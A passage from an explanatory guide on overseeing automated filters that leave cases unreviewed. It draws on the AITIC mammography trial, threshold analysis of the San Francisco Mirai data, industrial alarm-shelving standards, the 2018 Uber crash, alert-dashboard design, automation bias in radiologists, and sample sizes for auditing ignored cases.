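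People may also perform unusually well while they are being studied. de Vries and colleagues give this as one possible reason why routine reading found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women during their study, compared with 8.0 in earlier data from the same site. There is little official help with such problems. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found no formal guidance for silent trials in healthcare.

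### The AITIC trial

AITIC, which Elías-Cabot and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, tested a system that clears mammograms without a human reader. The study ran in the public screening programme of Córdoba, Spain, from March 2022 to January 2024, and included 31,301 women aged 50 to 71. Ordinary digital mammograms were used for 17,333 of the women, and tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast, for the other 13,968.

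The investigators assessed each exam in two ways. Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read it without AI. Under the AI strategy, a program called Transpara first scored it from 1 to 10. Exams that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal with no further reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's support. Because both strategies were used on the same women, differences between the results can't come from differences between groups of women. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, a summary of the trial, gives the counts.

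| | Standard strategy | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Exams that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Total readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers that only this strategy found | 24 | 54 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 13.19% | 13.23% |

The two strategies together found 252 cancers, 174 of which both found. The AI strategy cleared 19,917 exams, cut the reading work by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers than the other strategy (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%). It easily met the investigators' noninferiority margin of 5%, which equals about ten of the 198 cancers the other strategy found.

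It failed the same test on recalls, which rose by 14.8% (9.0% to 20.6%). The percentages in the table imply that about 220 more women had to come back for tests, for a net gain of 30 detected cancers. Whether that is a good trade-off is debatable, but the investigators had fixed the margin beforehand, so they had to report the rise as a failure.

The cleared exams included 11 cancers that standard reading had found, so the false omission rate is at least 11 / 19,917 = 0.055%, or about one in 1,800. The software sorted exams far better than chance, since clearing the same number at random would have missed about 160 of the 252 known cancers.

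The 0.055% is a lower bound because the only check on a cleared exam was the standard reading. If the AI cleared a cancer and both radiologists also missed it, that cancer isn't among the 252 and may be found only when the woman develops symptoms or attends her next screening. The count of 11 is also subject to chance. It is compatible with a long-run average of about 5 to 20, which puts the rate of *known* misses between 0.03% and 0.10%.

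The average also combines two kinds of exam with different rates. Nine of the 11 cancers were in tomosynthesis exams. Judging by the reported workload reductions, the AI cleared about 9,150 tomosynthesis exams and 10,760 ordinary mammograms, so roughly 0.10% and 0.02% of the cleared exams had cancer. With so few cancers, some of the difference may be due to chance. But the AI strategy also didn't clearly improve detection in tomosynthesis exams, so a clinic that uses only tomosynthesis shouldn't rely on the overall result.

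The 11 cancers are 5.6% of those that standard reading found. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a retrospective Norwegian study in which a similar plan would have cut reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. The 5.6% and 2.7% figures both leave out cancers that nobody found.

ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), a statement by the maker of Transpara, compares 11 cancers missed with the software to 54 missed without it. This comparison is too generous to the software because it counts only the cancers that the AI cleared. Radiologists reading with the AI's support overlooked another 13, so the AI strategy missed 24 of the cancers that standard reading found. The fair comparison is 24 to 54, which still favours the AI strategy. The company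 also points out that 91% of the missed cancers had been spotted by only one of the two standard readers, which suggests that they were hard to see.

However, the trial tested AI support and AI clearing together, and the gain came from the support. Radiologists didn't read the cleared exams, so all 54 extra cancers were found in the 11,384 exams they read with AI support. Clearing the other exams saved about 40,000 readings but missed 11 cancers. A programme with enough radiologists could have used AI support on the high-scoring exams and kept reading the rest, and might have found 239 cancers instead of 228.

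The number of extra cancers may also overstate the benefit of finding them. The AI strategy found 10.1% more invasive cancers but 35% more carcinomas in situ, an early form that in some women would never have become dangerous.

### Choosing the threshold

AITIC's cut-off between 7 and 8 wasn't new. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review, includes a German study by Balta (2020) that tried ten cut-offs on 17,895 past exams and used the same one as its main threshold. In that study, one reader still checked the low-scoring exams. Trying a cut-off on past exams first and then testing it on new ones is sound, because a threshold picked for doing well on one set of cases partly reflects chance features of that set.

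A threshold set on earlier data may flag a different share of exams later, even at the same site. The vendor had advised de Vries and colleagues to recalibrate the AI, but they had no time, so they took their thresholds from earlier data. At one of these thresholds, the AI flagged 14.6% of exams, compared with 13.0% in the earlier data. They suggest that chance or an update to the mammography machines may explain the difference.

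Bernstein and colleagues show how to compare thresholds. They used 114,229 screening mammograms taken at the University of California, San Francisco, between 2006 and 2023. Radiologists had read every one at the time, so an archive like this can stand in for a parallel run, although it can't reveal faults such as the session timeout. Within a year, 864 of the women (0.76%) were diagnosed with breast cancer. The radiologists had recalled 716 of them and missed 148. The researchers scored every exam with Mirai, an open-source model that estimates the risk of cancer within a year, and calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the exams below a given score.

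They distinguish three rates, each with the number of cleared exams as its denominator:

- The *gross false omission rate* counts every cancer among the cleared exams.
- The *net false omission rate* counts only those that the radiologists had caught, since the others would have been missed anyway.
- The *adjusted net false omission rate* then subtracts the extra cancers that radiologists might find in the remaining exams because they have fewer to read.

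At a threshold of 0.20, the cleared exams contain 223 cancers. Radiologists had missed 82 of them, so the net loss is 141. They had also missed 66 cancers in the exams that Mirai would not have cleared. If they now found 30% of those, or about 20, the adjusted loss would be 121.

| | Threshold 0.20 | Threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Exams cleared | 85,220 (75%) | 41,127 (36%) |
| Gross: all cancers cleared | 223 (0.26%) | 49 (0.12%) |
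| Net: cancers radiologists had caught | 141 (0.17%) | 30 (0.07%) |
| Adjusted: after an assumed 30% gain | 121 (0.14%) | none |

(The exact result for the last cell is slightly better than none. Thirty per cent of 129 missed cancers is 39, nine more than the 30 lost.)

The higher threshold looks harmless in percentages, but it would nearly double the number of missed cancers, from 148 to 289, if detection in the remaining exams did not improve. The lower threshold would raise the number to 178.

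The net rate is the right one for judging what an organisation loses when it withdraws review, but it makes the system look better than it is wherever the existing reviewers are poor. The more cancers they overlook, the fewer of the AI's misses the net rate counts, so the gross rate is worth asking for as well.

The threshold of 0.20 comes from Youden's J, a standard formula that picks the score where sensitivity plus specificity is highest. *Sensitivity* is the share of cancers that the model keeps for review, and *specificity* is the share of healthy women's exams that it clears. The formula gives a percentage point of each equal weight. In this archive, a point of sensitivity is about 9 cancers and a point of specificity is about 1,130 healthy exams, so the formula implicitly trades one more cleared cancer for about 130 fewer exams to read. Reading those exams would take a radiologist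 about two hours, at the rate of roughly a minute each that de Vries and colleagues cite. Few hospitals would accept this trade if someone stated it openly, and Bernstein and colleagues use the threshold only for illustration.

The rate of missed cancers among exams just below the threshold is a better guide to whether the threshold is too high than the rate across the whole ignored set, because those exams are the riskiest in the set. With a threshold of 0.05, Mirai clears about 1,370 exams for each cancer it misses that radiologists would have caught. Raising the threshold to 0.20 clears another 44,093 exams and misses another 111 such cancers, about one for every 400 additional exams.

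### Whether people find more when they read less

The claim that the lower threshold leads to no additional missed cancers depends entirely on the 30% figure. Bernstein and colleagues call this figure hypothetical and also show results for 10%, 50% and 70%. It is more useful to calculate from their counts how large the gain would have to be for the plan to break even.

| Threshold | Exams cleared | Caught cancers lost | Missed cancers in the remaining exams | Gain needed to break even |
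|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% | 2 | 147 | 1% |
| 0.03 | 21% | 11 | 142 | 8% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 30 | 129 | 23% |
| 0.10 | 56% | 75 | 100 | 75% |
| 0.20 | 75% | 141 | 66 | impossible |

Breaking even becomes impossible at a threshold of 0.12, where Mirai clears 61% of exams. At 0.20, even if radiologists found every cancer in the remaining exams, the programme would still find 75 fewer cancers than it would without Mirai.

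Some evidence suggests that people catch more of the positive cases when such cases are more common. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, gave three Swedish radiologists the mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer, without telling them the proportion. Radiologists in the original screening had caught 232 of the 379 cancers. The study's readers caught 307 without AI, a net gain of 75. That is 51% of the 147 cancers originally missed, well above the assumed 30%.

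But half the women in that study had cancer. After Mirai clears the exams below 0.05, 1.1% of the remaining women have cancer, compared with 0.76% before, and even at 0.20 the share is 2.2%. A radiologist could hardly notice the first change. The study's readers also weren't the original readers, had no earlier images to compare and knew that their decisions wouldn't affect any patient. The study shows that a gain is possible, but it can't support a figure of 30% for such a small change in prevalence.

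The extra detections came with more false recalls. Radiologists in the original screening had wrongly recalled 6 of the 379 healthy women, and the study's readers wrongly recalled 124. At the 0.05 threshold, clearing exams would spare 2,444 healthy women a recall. That benefit would disappear if radiologists' specificity on the remaining exams fell by 3.4 percentage points, and in the Swedish study it fell by 31 points. When the same readers had AI support, they wrongly recalled only 53 healthy women but caught fewer cancers, 284 instead of 307.

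AITIC offers a more realistic test, since about 2% of the exams that its AI passed to radiologists contained a known cancer. In those exams, standard reading found 187 cancers and the AI strategy found 228, or 22% more. For Bernstein and colleagues, breaking even at 0.05 requires a much smaller increase of 4.4%, or 30 cancers on top of the 686 that radiologists had found in the remaining exams.

This makes their assumption more plausible, but AITIC's radiologists had AI support as well as a shorter list, and the trial can't separate the two effects. AITIC also counted every cancer it found, whereas the San Francisco data count a cancer as missed only if a doctor diagnosed it within a year. Some of the women whose extra cancers AITIC found would therefore have been recorded as healthy in that data. The 30% remains a guess for any clinic that only shortens the list. Bernstein and colleagues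 propose measuring the gain by having radiologists read the same cases without AI and then with the AI clearing exams at several thresholds. Until a clinic has done that, a threshold that needs little or no gain would be prudent, such as 0.03, which still clears a fifth of the exams.

### Withdrawing review

An organisation can phase out review below the threshold, starting with the lowest scores, where a mistake in the estimates does the least harm. In the San Francisco data, exams scoring up to 0.02 make up 10% of the total and contain 3 of the 864 cancers.

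Before people stop reviewing, supervisors also have to decide what happens to cases that the system never scores. In the Scottish study, a timeout and the software's exclusions left more than a third of the women without an AI result. If the software treats a missing score as a low one, these cases will be ignored even though nothing has assessed them. The safe default is to send every unscored case to a person.

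The approval should cover only the set-up that the organisation tested, including the software version, the threshold and the equipment that produces the inputs. De Vries and colleagues paused changes to the mammography machines during their study because earlier work had shown that such changes can affect the AI's performance. An organisation that will eventually change its equipment needs to know which changes will require a new parallel run.

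A parallel run can't show how reviewers will behave afterwards, because during the run they see the full mix of cases. Afterwards, they see only the cases the software escalates and know that it has flagged each one as suspicious, which may make them more alert or more inclined to recall people needlessly. Supervisors can still measure the recall rate and the number of important cases found per month after the change, and compare both with the figures from the parallel run.

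Even with good results, an organisation may also lack permission to withdraw review. AITIC tested using Transpara to rule out exams without a reader, but ScreenPoint Medical states that neither its US clearance nor its European certificate covers that use.

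## Records and displays that make ignored cases visible

Once people stop reviewing cases below the threshold, later checks of an ignored case depend on what the system stored about it at the time. Before they stop reviewing these cases, supervisors therefore have to decide what the system will log. They also need a way to look at the logged cases without returning them all to the queue.

### What to record

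The simplest log is a count, such as "80,000 cases ignored in March". A supervisor can compare counts from different months, but the comparison can miss a fault. If a faulty rule hid 10,000 more cases in April while the model happened to ignore 10,000 fewer, the count would still be 80,000.

To audit what a system ignored, supervisors need an entry for each ignored case. With only a count, they can't draw any of the 80,000 cases for review, check whether a patient who later fell ill was among them, or find the other cases affected by a fault they have just discovered.

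| What to store for each case | What supervisors can do with it |
|---|---|
| The input, as the software received it | Judge the case afresh |
| The score, and the threshold at that moment | Find borderline cases and work out what another threshold would have done |
| The software version and settings | Compare results before and after an update |
| The reason: the rule, cluster or model responsible | Find every case that one bad rule has hidden |
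| The time, the source and a case number | Connect the case with what happened later |

The input takes up the most space in a record, so it is the most tempting part to leave out. Without it, a reviewer can confirm that the software followed its instructions, for example that a case scored 0.03 when the threshold was 0.05, but can't tell whether the case was routine. A link to the original file may not be enough, because a scan can be intact in the hospital's archive but have reached the software blank or cropped.

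The reason a system can record for ignoring a case depends on the type of system. For a hand-written rule, the reason is the rule's name. Carbon Filter, the alert filter described earlier, could log which cluster an alert matched. Some models produce only a score, so the system can store only that score and the version number.

Organisations that can't keep every input for long, because of cost or privacy, can keep the short fields for every case and the full input for a random portion. If they draw audit samples, they should also log each case's probability of being audited, which they will need to estimate the miss rate. The records have to last at least as long as misses take to surface, which in breast screening can mean until the woman's next appointment.

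A standing suppression rule needs its own record. People often write such rules for a temporary problem, such as a backup program that sets off an alert every night, and the rule can easily stay in force after the program is gone. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Principles for alarm system design* (2001), written for offshore oil and gas installations, recommends that the system require certain details before any change to the alarms takes effect. Its examples are the person responsible, the reason and, for temporary changes, the expected duration, possibly with an automatic notice when the time is up.

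An expiry date is safer than a notice because nobody realizes when the owner has forgotten about a permanent rule. If a forgotten rule expires, the cases come back and somebody complains.

US pipeline law requires this kind of check. Under the federal rule *Control room management*, published in the eCFR, companies must look at least once a month for safety-related measuring points whose alarms have been inhibited, or that have been off the monitoring system, for longer than the maintenance or other work required. They must correct the deficiencies they find and keep records for inspectors. A company would struggle to comply without first writing down how long each job should take.

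### How the process industries hide alarms

Refineries, chemical plants and oil platforms have the most mature rules for hiding information from operators. The main standards are ISA-18.2, which the International Society of Automation first published in 2009, and its international counterpart, IEC 62682. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) summarises ISA-18.2 but also promotes the company's own control systems.

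These industries hide alarms because having too many is dangerous. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that operators at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, faced 3,712 alarms in the nearly 12 hours before a fatal fire in 2022, and that the excess contributed to delays and errors. The alarms averaged more than 50 every ten minutes, while the standard's limit for a manageable load is an average of two, according to Siemens.

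ISA-18.2 allows three ways of hiding an alarm while the condition behind it persists.

| Method | Who or what hides the alarm | When it comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Shelving | Usually an operator, because the alarm is a nuisance | When a time limit runs out, or earlier if someone unshelves it |
| Suppression by design | Logic in the alarm system, for example hiding a low-flow alarm when the pump has stopped | When the condition in the logic no longer holds |
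| Out of service | Usually maintenance staff, by hand | After the work and any required testing |

A system that offers shelving must display every shelved alarm, and it must also have a complete list of alarms that are out of service. Siemens advises staff to review the second list before restarting equipment. A draft of IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2020) has separate sections on the displays for each of the three suppression methods. Siemens' *Improving alarm management with ISA-18.2* (2014) sets a target of zero alarms suppressed outside approved methods. To check this, a plant has to compare its current settings with the approved ones. For a learned filter, supervisors can similarly compare the running version and threshold with those that passed the parallel run.

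The rules also cover what should happen when the system lacks reliable information. The Norwegian guidance forbids suppressing an alarm based on an unreliable signal. The OPC Foundation's standard for exchanging industrial data requires that an alarm return to unshelved if the software can't determine after a restart whether someone had shelved it. Sending every unscored case to a person follows the same principle.

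Siemens and the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate disagree on how visible shelved alarms should be. Siemens would remove a shelved alarm from the active list and clear its mark from the operators' plant diagrams, leaving it only on the list of shelved alarms. The Directorate would keep every active alarm on the detailed diagrams, with suppressed or shelved ones labeled as such and less conspicuous than the rest.

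The Norwegian approach seems better suited to a filter, because someone who opens a patient's file for another reason would see a mark next to the scan but may never think to consult a list of ignored scans. The wording of the mark matters. Participants in Patterson and Kunar's experiments missed more cancers when every image carried a message about whether the software had found one. "No person has read this scan" is accurate and less reassuring than "normal", although those experiments didn't test it.

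A learned filter most resembles suppression by design, because in both, software hides the case without anyone deciding to. But engineers can read the logic that hides a low-flow alarm while a pump is stopped, and the alarm returns when the pump restarts. No such condition brings back an X-ray that a learned filter has cleared, so it stays hidden unless someone looks for it.

An oil platform may have thousands of alarm points, but operators shelve only a few at a time, so one person can read the whole list. The filter in the running example, by contrast, ignores about 2,700 cases a day. The industrial rules therefore transfer well to suppression rules, which are few enough to list with their owners and expiry dates, but less well to individual cases. The industrial rules are also based on engineering consensus, and neither Siemens nor the Norwegian guidance gives measurements of how many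 wrongly hidden alarms such lists help operators find.

### A suppression the operator couldn't see

In March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

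Uber was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason, so it built in a one-second pause called action suppression. The pause began when avoiding a collision would take harder or more abrupt braking than a set limit. During that second, the system checked the hazard and calculated another path, or the operator could take over. The system did not alert the operator when the pause began. Uber's engineers wrote this suppression into the software, so it was not something the system had learned.

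| Seconds before impact | What the system did | Alert to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian and classified her as a vehicle | None |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switched repeatedly between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | None |
| 1.2 | Recognised that a collision was imminent and began action suppression | None |
| 0.2 | Ended the suppression and planned a gradual slowdown | Sound |
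| 0.02 | Handed over control when the operator turned the wheel | |

The system recognised the danger so late because it was also designed to discard the record of the woman's earlier movements each time it reclassified her. As a result, it often treated her as a stationary object outside the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

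The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her, so the hidden pause wasn't the main cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. The operator looked down for about five of the last six seconds. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

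An alert at the start of the pause would have come 1.2 seconds before impact. If the operator took a second to react, she would have had a fifth of a second left to brake. An earlier warning would have helped more, since the system had already spent over four seconds before the pause tracking something it couldn't identify. But sounding an alert for every unidentified object may bring back the false alarms that Uber wanted to avoid.

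A second, independent system could have helped without depending on the operator's attention. The car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and automatic braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. The automatic braking alone avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. A record of what a system suppresses should also include the other safeguards that are off while it runs.

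Uber's system kept a detailed log, which let investigators reconstruct the crash to within a fraction of a second. Supervisors of such a system also have to use the log, because a one-second pause is too short to supervise by watching a list. They can pull out every suppression with its recording and check how often the hazard was real. After the crash, Uber changed the software to retain an object's movements when it reclassified the object, and to brake up to its limit even if it could no longer avoid a collision. Uber also made Volvo's warning and braking available while its own system was driving.

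### Ways to show the ignored cases

Most filters work slowly enough for people to look at ignored cases while they can still act on them. SmiKar's *Auditing the AI's Dismissed Alerts* describes a simple arrangement for this in Burrow, SmiKar's own dashboard for security alerts.

Burrow's AI judges whether alerts are real, and by default the dashboard hides the ones it dismisses from the two tabs where operators do most of their work. One switch shows alerts that the AI dismissed before the system had emailed anyone about them, and another shows alerts that it dismissed after an email had gone out. Emailed alerts mostly stay visible anyway, so that someone who gets an email can find the alert it refers to. Having separate switches is useful because the first shows the alerts that no person has heard of, which are the ones ignored in the strict sense.

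Both switches turn off when the operator refreshes the page. A "Dismissed" tab always lists everything that the AI or an operator has dismissed. To overrule the AI, an operator changes the alert's status, and the alert stays in view until the operator closes it. Burrow logs who changed the status, the AI's original decision and the operator's new one. SmiKar suggests turning on the first switch once per shift and reviewing the list for the last 24 hours, or the last seven days if there are few alerts.

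A switch shows ignored cases among the others, so an operator can see that the AI dismissed one alert about a user while escalating two more about the same person, but someone has to remember to use it. A separate list is always available and easy to search, which helps when a supervisor already has a case in mind, but supervisors may never open its tab. Siemens describes an icon that becomes active only when hidden alarms exist. That works in a plant where operators shelve few alarms, but with 2,700 newly ignored cases a day the icon would always be active.

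Reading the whole list also becomes impractical at that volume. At ten seconds per case, reviewing a day's ignored cases in the running example would take more than seven hours. A reviewer who stops after half an hour has seen only the cases at the top, which may all come from the same few hours or the same source.

Grouping ignored cases by reason makes a large number of them readable. In Carbon Filter, 1,638 clusters covered more than half of a month's alerts. A supervisor could plausibly read a list of that length, with a description, a count and the change since last month for each cluster. The list is useful for spotting a group that has suddenly grown or that the system should never have ignored, but it is a poor way to find a single miss inside a large, familiar group, which is where alerts about an attacker who imitates ordinary activity would end up.

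The counts have to show how many cases were ignored. *Alarm shelving and suppression*, the documentation for the industrial control product WinCC OA, describes a dashboard that counts shelved alerts but counts suppressed alert handlers rather than suppressed alerts. A supervisor can see how many handlers are suppressed, but not how many alerts they would have raised.

Sorting by score puts the cases nearest the threshold first, where a reviewer is likely to find the most misses per hour. In the San Francisco mammograms, exams scoring between 0.05 and 0.20 were more than three times as likely as lower-scoring exams to show a cancer that radiologists had caught.

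Sorting ignored cases by score helps reviewers find misses near the threshold, but a reviewer who always starts there will never see the cases that the system ignored with great confidence, including any kind of case it has learned to ignore altogether. Reviewers also can't use the misses they find there to estimate how many the whole ignored set contains, because the system is most likely to be wrong near the threshold.

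Reopening a case should take one step, whichever view people use. If it requires a form and a manager's approval, people will do it only when they are nearly certain, so they won't reopen the many misses that look only slightly odd. Hiding a case should take more effort than bringing it back. The Norwegian guidance requires special authorisation for changes to critical alarms, while the OPC Foundation's standard lets a user unshelve an alarm (restore it after temporarily hiding it) at any time.

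SmiKar's documentation describes a log of overrides but no log of checks in which the operator agreed with the AI. Without both, an auditor cannot tell how often the dismissals that operators checked were wrong. Three overrides in a month could mean that operators opened 30 dismissed alerts and found one in ten wrongly dismissed, or that they opened 3,000 and found one in a thousand. The fix is simple, since the software only has to record which ignored cases someone opened and what they concluded.

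### How the display affects the reviewer

Burrow puts a badge with the AI's verdict next to each alert it has dismissed. In normal work this is helpful, but it is a problem when the operator is supposed to be checking that verdict. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, measured how much such a label can matter. (This experiment is separate from the Mirai analysis by Bernstein, Chung and colleagues.)

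Six radiologists judged the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, deciding each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, each X-ray came with the label "Normal" or "Abnormal", supposedly from a different AI program each time. One of the researchers had actually chosen the labels, which were the same in all three sessions. They were correct for 78 X-rays, wrongly "Abnormal" for 8 and wrongly "Normal" for 4 that showed cancer.

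In two of these sessions, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's results would stay on file. In another, they said the results would be deleted. In the last session, a box also outlined the suspicious area on every X-ray labelled "Abnormal".

| Session | Cancers overlooked when the label was wrongly "Normal" (95% confidence interval) | Unneeded follow-ups when the label was wrongly "Abnormal" |
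|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% (0.4% to 16.0%) | 51.4% |
| Label, kept on file | 33.0% (21.5% to 46.9%) | 86.0% |
| Label, deleted afterwards | 26.7% (17.7% to 38.1%) | 80.5% |
| Label, kept on file, with boxes | 20.7% (9.4% to 39.6%) | 80.5% |

A wrong "Normal" label led radiologists to overlook cancers that they nearly always caught without it. The increase in missed cancers was statistically significant in all three sessions with labels. The session without AI always came first, so the radiologists had already seen the films by the later sessions. If this familiarity had any effect, it should have helped them, which makes the result more convincing. Alberdi and colleagues also found that readers did worse on cancers their software had left unmarked.

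The effect of the boxes is more surprising, because none of the four overlooked cancers had one. Boxes on *other* films seem to have reduced the share overlooked from 33.0% to 20.7%. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved the radiologists effort on the flagged films and left them more attention for the rest. Or the boxes may have exposed some of the AI's mistakes, since a radiologist who sees a box around healthy lung has a reason to trust the next "Normal" less.

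There is too little data to choose between these explanations, or even to be confident that the boxes helped. The researchers excluded one radiologist who had partly seen through the cover story. Each figure for overlooked cancers is based on only 20 judgements, from five radiologists and four such cancers, and the gap between 33.0% and 20.7% amounts to two or three of them. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.04). The session with boxes was also always the last, so the radiologists had already judged every film three times. These weaknesses are a reason to test the design on more people, with the sessions in random order, before anyone relies on it.

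The study also had limits that affect all its results. The radiologists came from one site, knew they were taking part in research and saw far more cancer than they would in a clinic. The researchers argue that the true effects are probably larger, partly because they picked cancers that radiologists were likely to recognise. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

A screen for auditing ignored cases should hide the system's score and verdict until the reviewer has answered. Committing to an answer first did not help the physicians in Schlicker and colleagues' trial, but they then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. An auditor never needs to see the advice, because the software can compare the auditor's answer with its own afterwards if it logged its own.

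Keeping records may lead to more errors. Radiologists ordered more unneeded follow-ups in sessions where they believed the AI's results would stay on file than in sessions where they believed the results would be deleted (86.0% against 80.5%, p = 0.03). They also overlooked more cancers, though that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues think that people are less willing to contradict an AI when the disagreement is recorded. The effect could be stronger in real practice, where a lawyer might one day read the file.

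An audit needs the AI's verdicts, so instead of deleting them, an organisation could keep them in an audit log separate from the file that reviewers work in. It could also make clear that it expects reviewers to disagree with the system and won't hold it against them.

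## Sampling the ignored cases at random

To learn how often a filter is wrong about the cases it ignores, people have to read some of them. An *audit sample* is a set of ignored cases drawn for human review, and a case's *audit probability* is its chance of being drawn. When software picks the cases at random from the log, supervisors know this probability and can use the sample to estimate how many misses the whole ignored set contains, and how far off that estimate might be. Someone who picks cases by instinct may well find more misses, but can't estimate how many are left.

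### What a clean sample is worth

In a decent system, misses are so rare among the ignored cases that a random sample often contains none. Suppose a share *p* of the ignored cases are misses. A case drawn at random is routine with probability 1 − p, and *n* such cases are all routine with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean sample would take a lot of luck. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time, which leaves the values for which

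(1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≥ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p can be at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If n sampled cases contain no misses, the false omission rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

In the running example, the system ignores 80,000 cases a month, 40 of which are important, and people find another 360 important cases among those it escalates. A supervisor who reads 2,000 ignored cases and finds nothing wrong can conclude that the false omission rate is below 3/2,000, or 0.15%. But 0.15% of 80,000 is 120 misses, which would make the system's recall 360/480, or only 75%.

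| Ignored cases read, all routine | Highest plausible false omission rate | Misses that could remain | Lowest plausible recall | Chance of a clean sample at the true rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 800 | 31% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 240 | 60% | 61% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 120 | 75% | 37% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 40 | 90% | 5% |
| 12,000 | 0.025% | 20 | 95% | 0.2% |

Finding no wrongly ignored cases in a sample of 300 doesn't even rule out that the system discards cases at random, since random discarding would give a false omission rate of 0.4%. Ruling it out takes a sample of about 750 with no wrongly ignored cases.

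A supervisor needs about 6,000 clean cases to show that the rate is below 0.05%. A system with a true rate of 0.05% would pass this test only one time in 20, so a system must be well below the limit to have a fair chance of passing. With a true rate of 0.01%, or eight misses a month, it would pass 55% of the time. A supervisor who can tolerate missing only 5% of the important cases, the limit used earlier for setting a threshold, needs 12,000 clean cases. Reading them at a minute each would take 200 hours, compared with the about 1,300 hours that the filter saves.

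If the sample does contain misses, the 3 in the formula becomes a larger number: about 4.7 for one miss, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. For a sample of 2,000, this gives:

| Misses found | How often this happens at the true rate | Estimated misses among all 80,000 | Upper limit | Lowest plausible recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 | 120 | 75% |
| 1 | 37% | 40 | 190 | 65% |
| 2 | 18% | 80 | 250 | 59% |
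| 3 | 6% | 120 | 310 | 54% |

Two supervisors could therefore audit the same system correctly and in the same way, and one might report no misses while the other estimates 80. The upper limits are more useful than the estimates at this sample size, and an audit report that leaves them out is hard to interpret.

The arithmetic also assumes that nobody draws another sample because the first one looked bad. At the true rate, at least one of three samples of 2,000 will be clean about 75% of the time, so a vendor who is free to choose which sample to present can usually present a clean one. Logging every draw, including abandoned ones, prevents this. (Planned monthly samples are different, because supervisors keep all of them.)

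### Why the number matters more than the percentage

People often ask what percentage of the ignored cases they should check. The percentage has very little to do with how precise the result is. The standard error of a sampled rate, which measures its typical distance from the true rate, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) × √(1 − n/N)

where N is the size of the ignored set. N appears only in the last factor, and even for a sample of 10% that factor is 0.95. A sample of 2,000 is therefore about as informative for 8 million ignored cases as for 80,000.

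US law nevertheless requires laboratories to review slides from at least 10% of the cervical smear cases that their screeners have called negative (42 CFR 493.1274(c)(1)). The slides hold cells that screeners check for signs of cancer. A supervisor has to confirm the abnormal ones, but most negative slides get no second look, so they form an ignored set even though people did the sorting. CMS, the federal agency that publishes the guidance for inspectors, exempts some small laboratories, such as those with only one person, if they have another programme for detecting errors.

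The rule of three gives very different results for laboratories of different sizes, even if each follows the rule exactly and finds nothing.

| Negative cases a year | Cases reread | Highest plausible false omission rate | Misses that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 300 | 1% | 30 |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 0.1% | 30 |
| 300,000 | 30,000 | 0.01% | 30 |

The last column is constant because a 10% sample with no misses always puts the upper limit on the *number* of misses at about 3/0.10 = 30, or about 28 after allowing for the last factor in the formula. Thirty misses would be a very high error rate for the smallest laboratory but a very low one for the largest. A small laboratory therefore has to reread much more than 10% to learn its error rate, while a large one could reread a smaller share and learn nearly as much.

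Besides measuring errors, the rule can correct some of them before they reach the patient, since laboratories must finish the review before they report the results of the selected cases. A percentage makes sense for that purpose because rereading 10% gives every missed abnormality at least a one-in-ten chance of a second look.

Lawyers who use software to sort documents often have a similar confusion. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (2026), point out that people often cite 385 documents as enough to estimate recall to within five percentage points. The calculation requires 385 *relevant* documents in the sample. In the running example, where 0.4% of cases matter, a random sample of all cases would have to include about 96,000 of the month's 100,000 to contain that many.

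Sampling only the ignored cases takes less work, because people have already read the escalated ones. Even so, measuring a recall of 90% to within five points would require sampling about 19,000 of the 80,000 ignored cases. For most organisations, showing that the miss rate is below some limit is more realistic than measuring it precisely.

### The Broiler Chicken order

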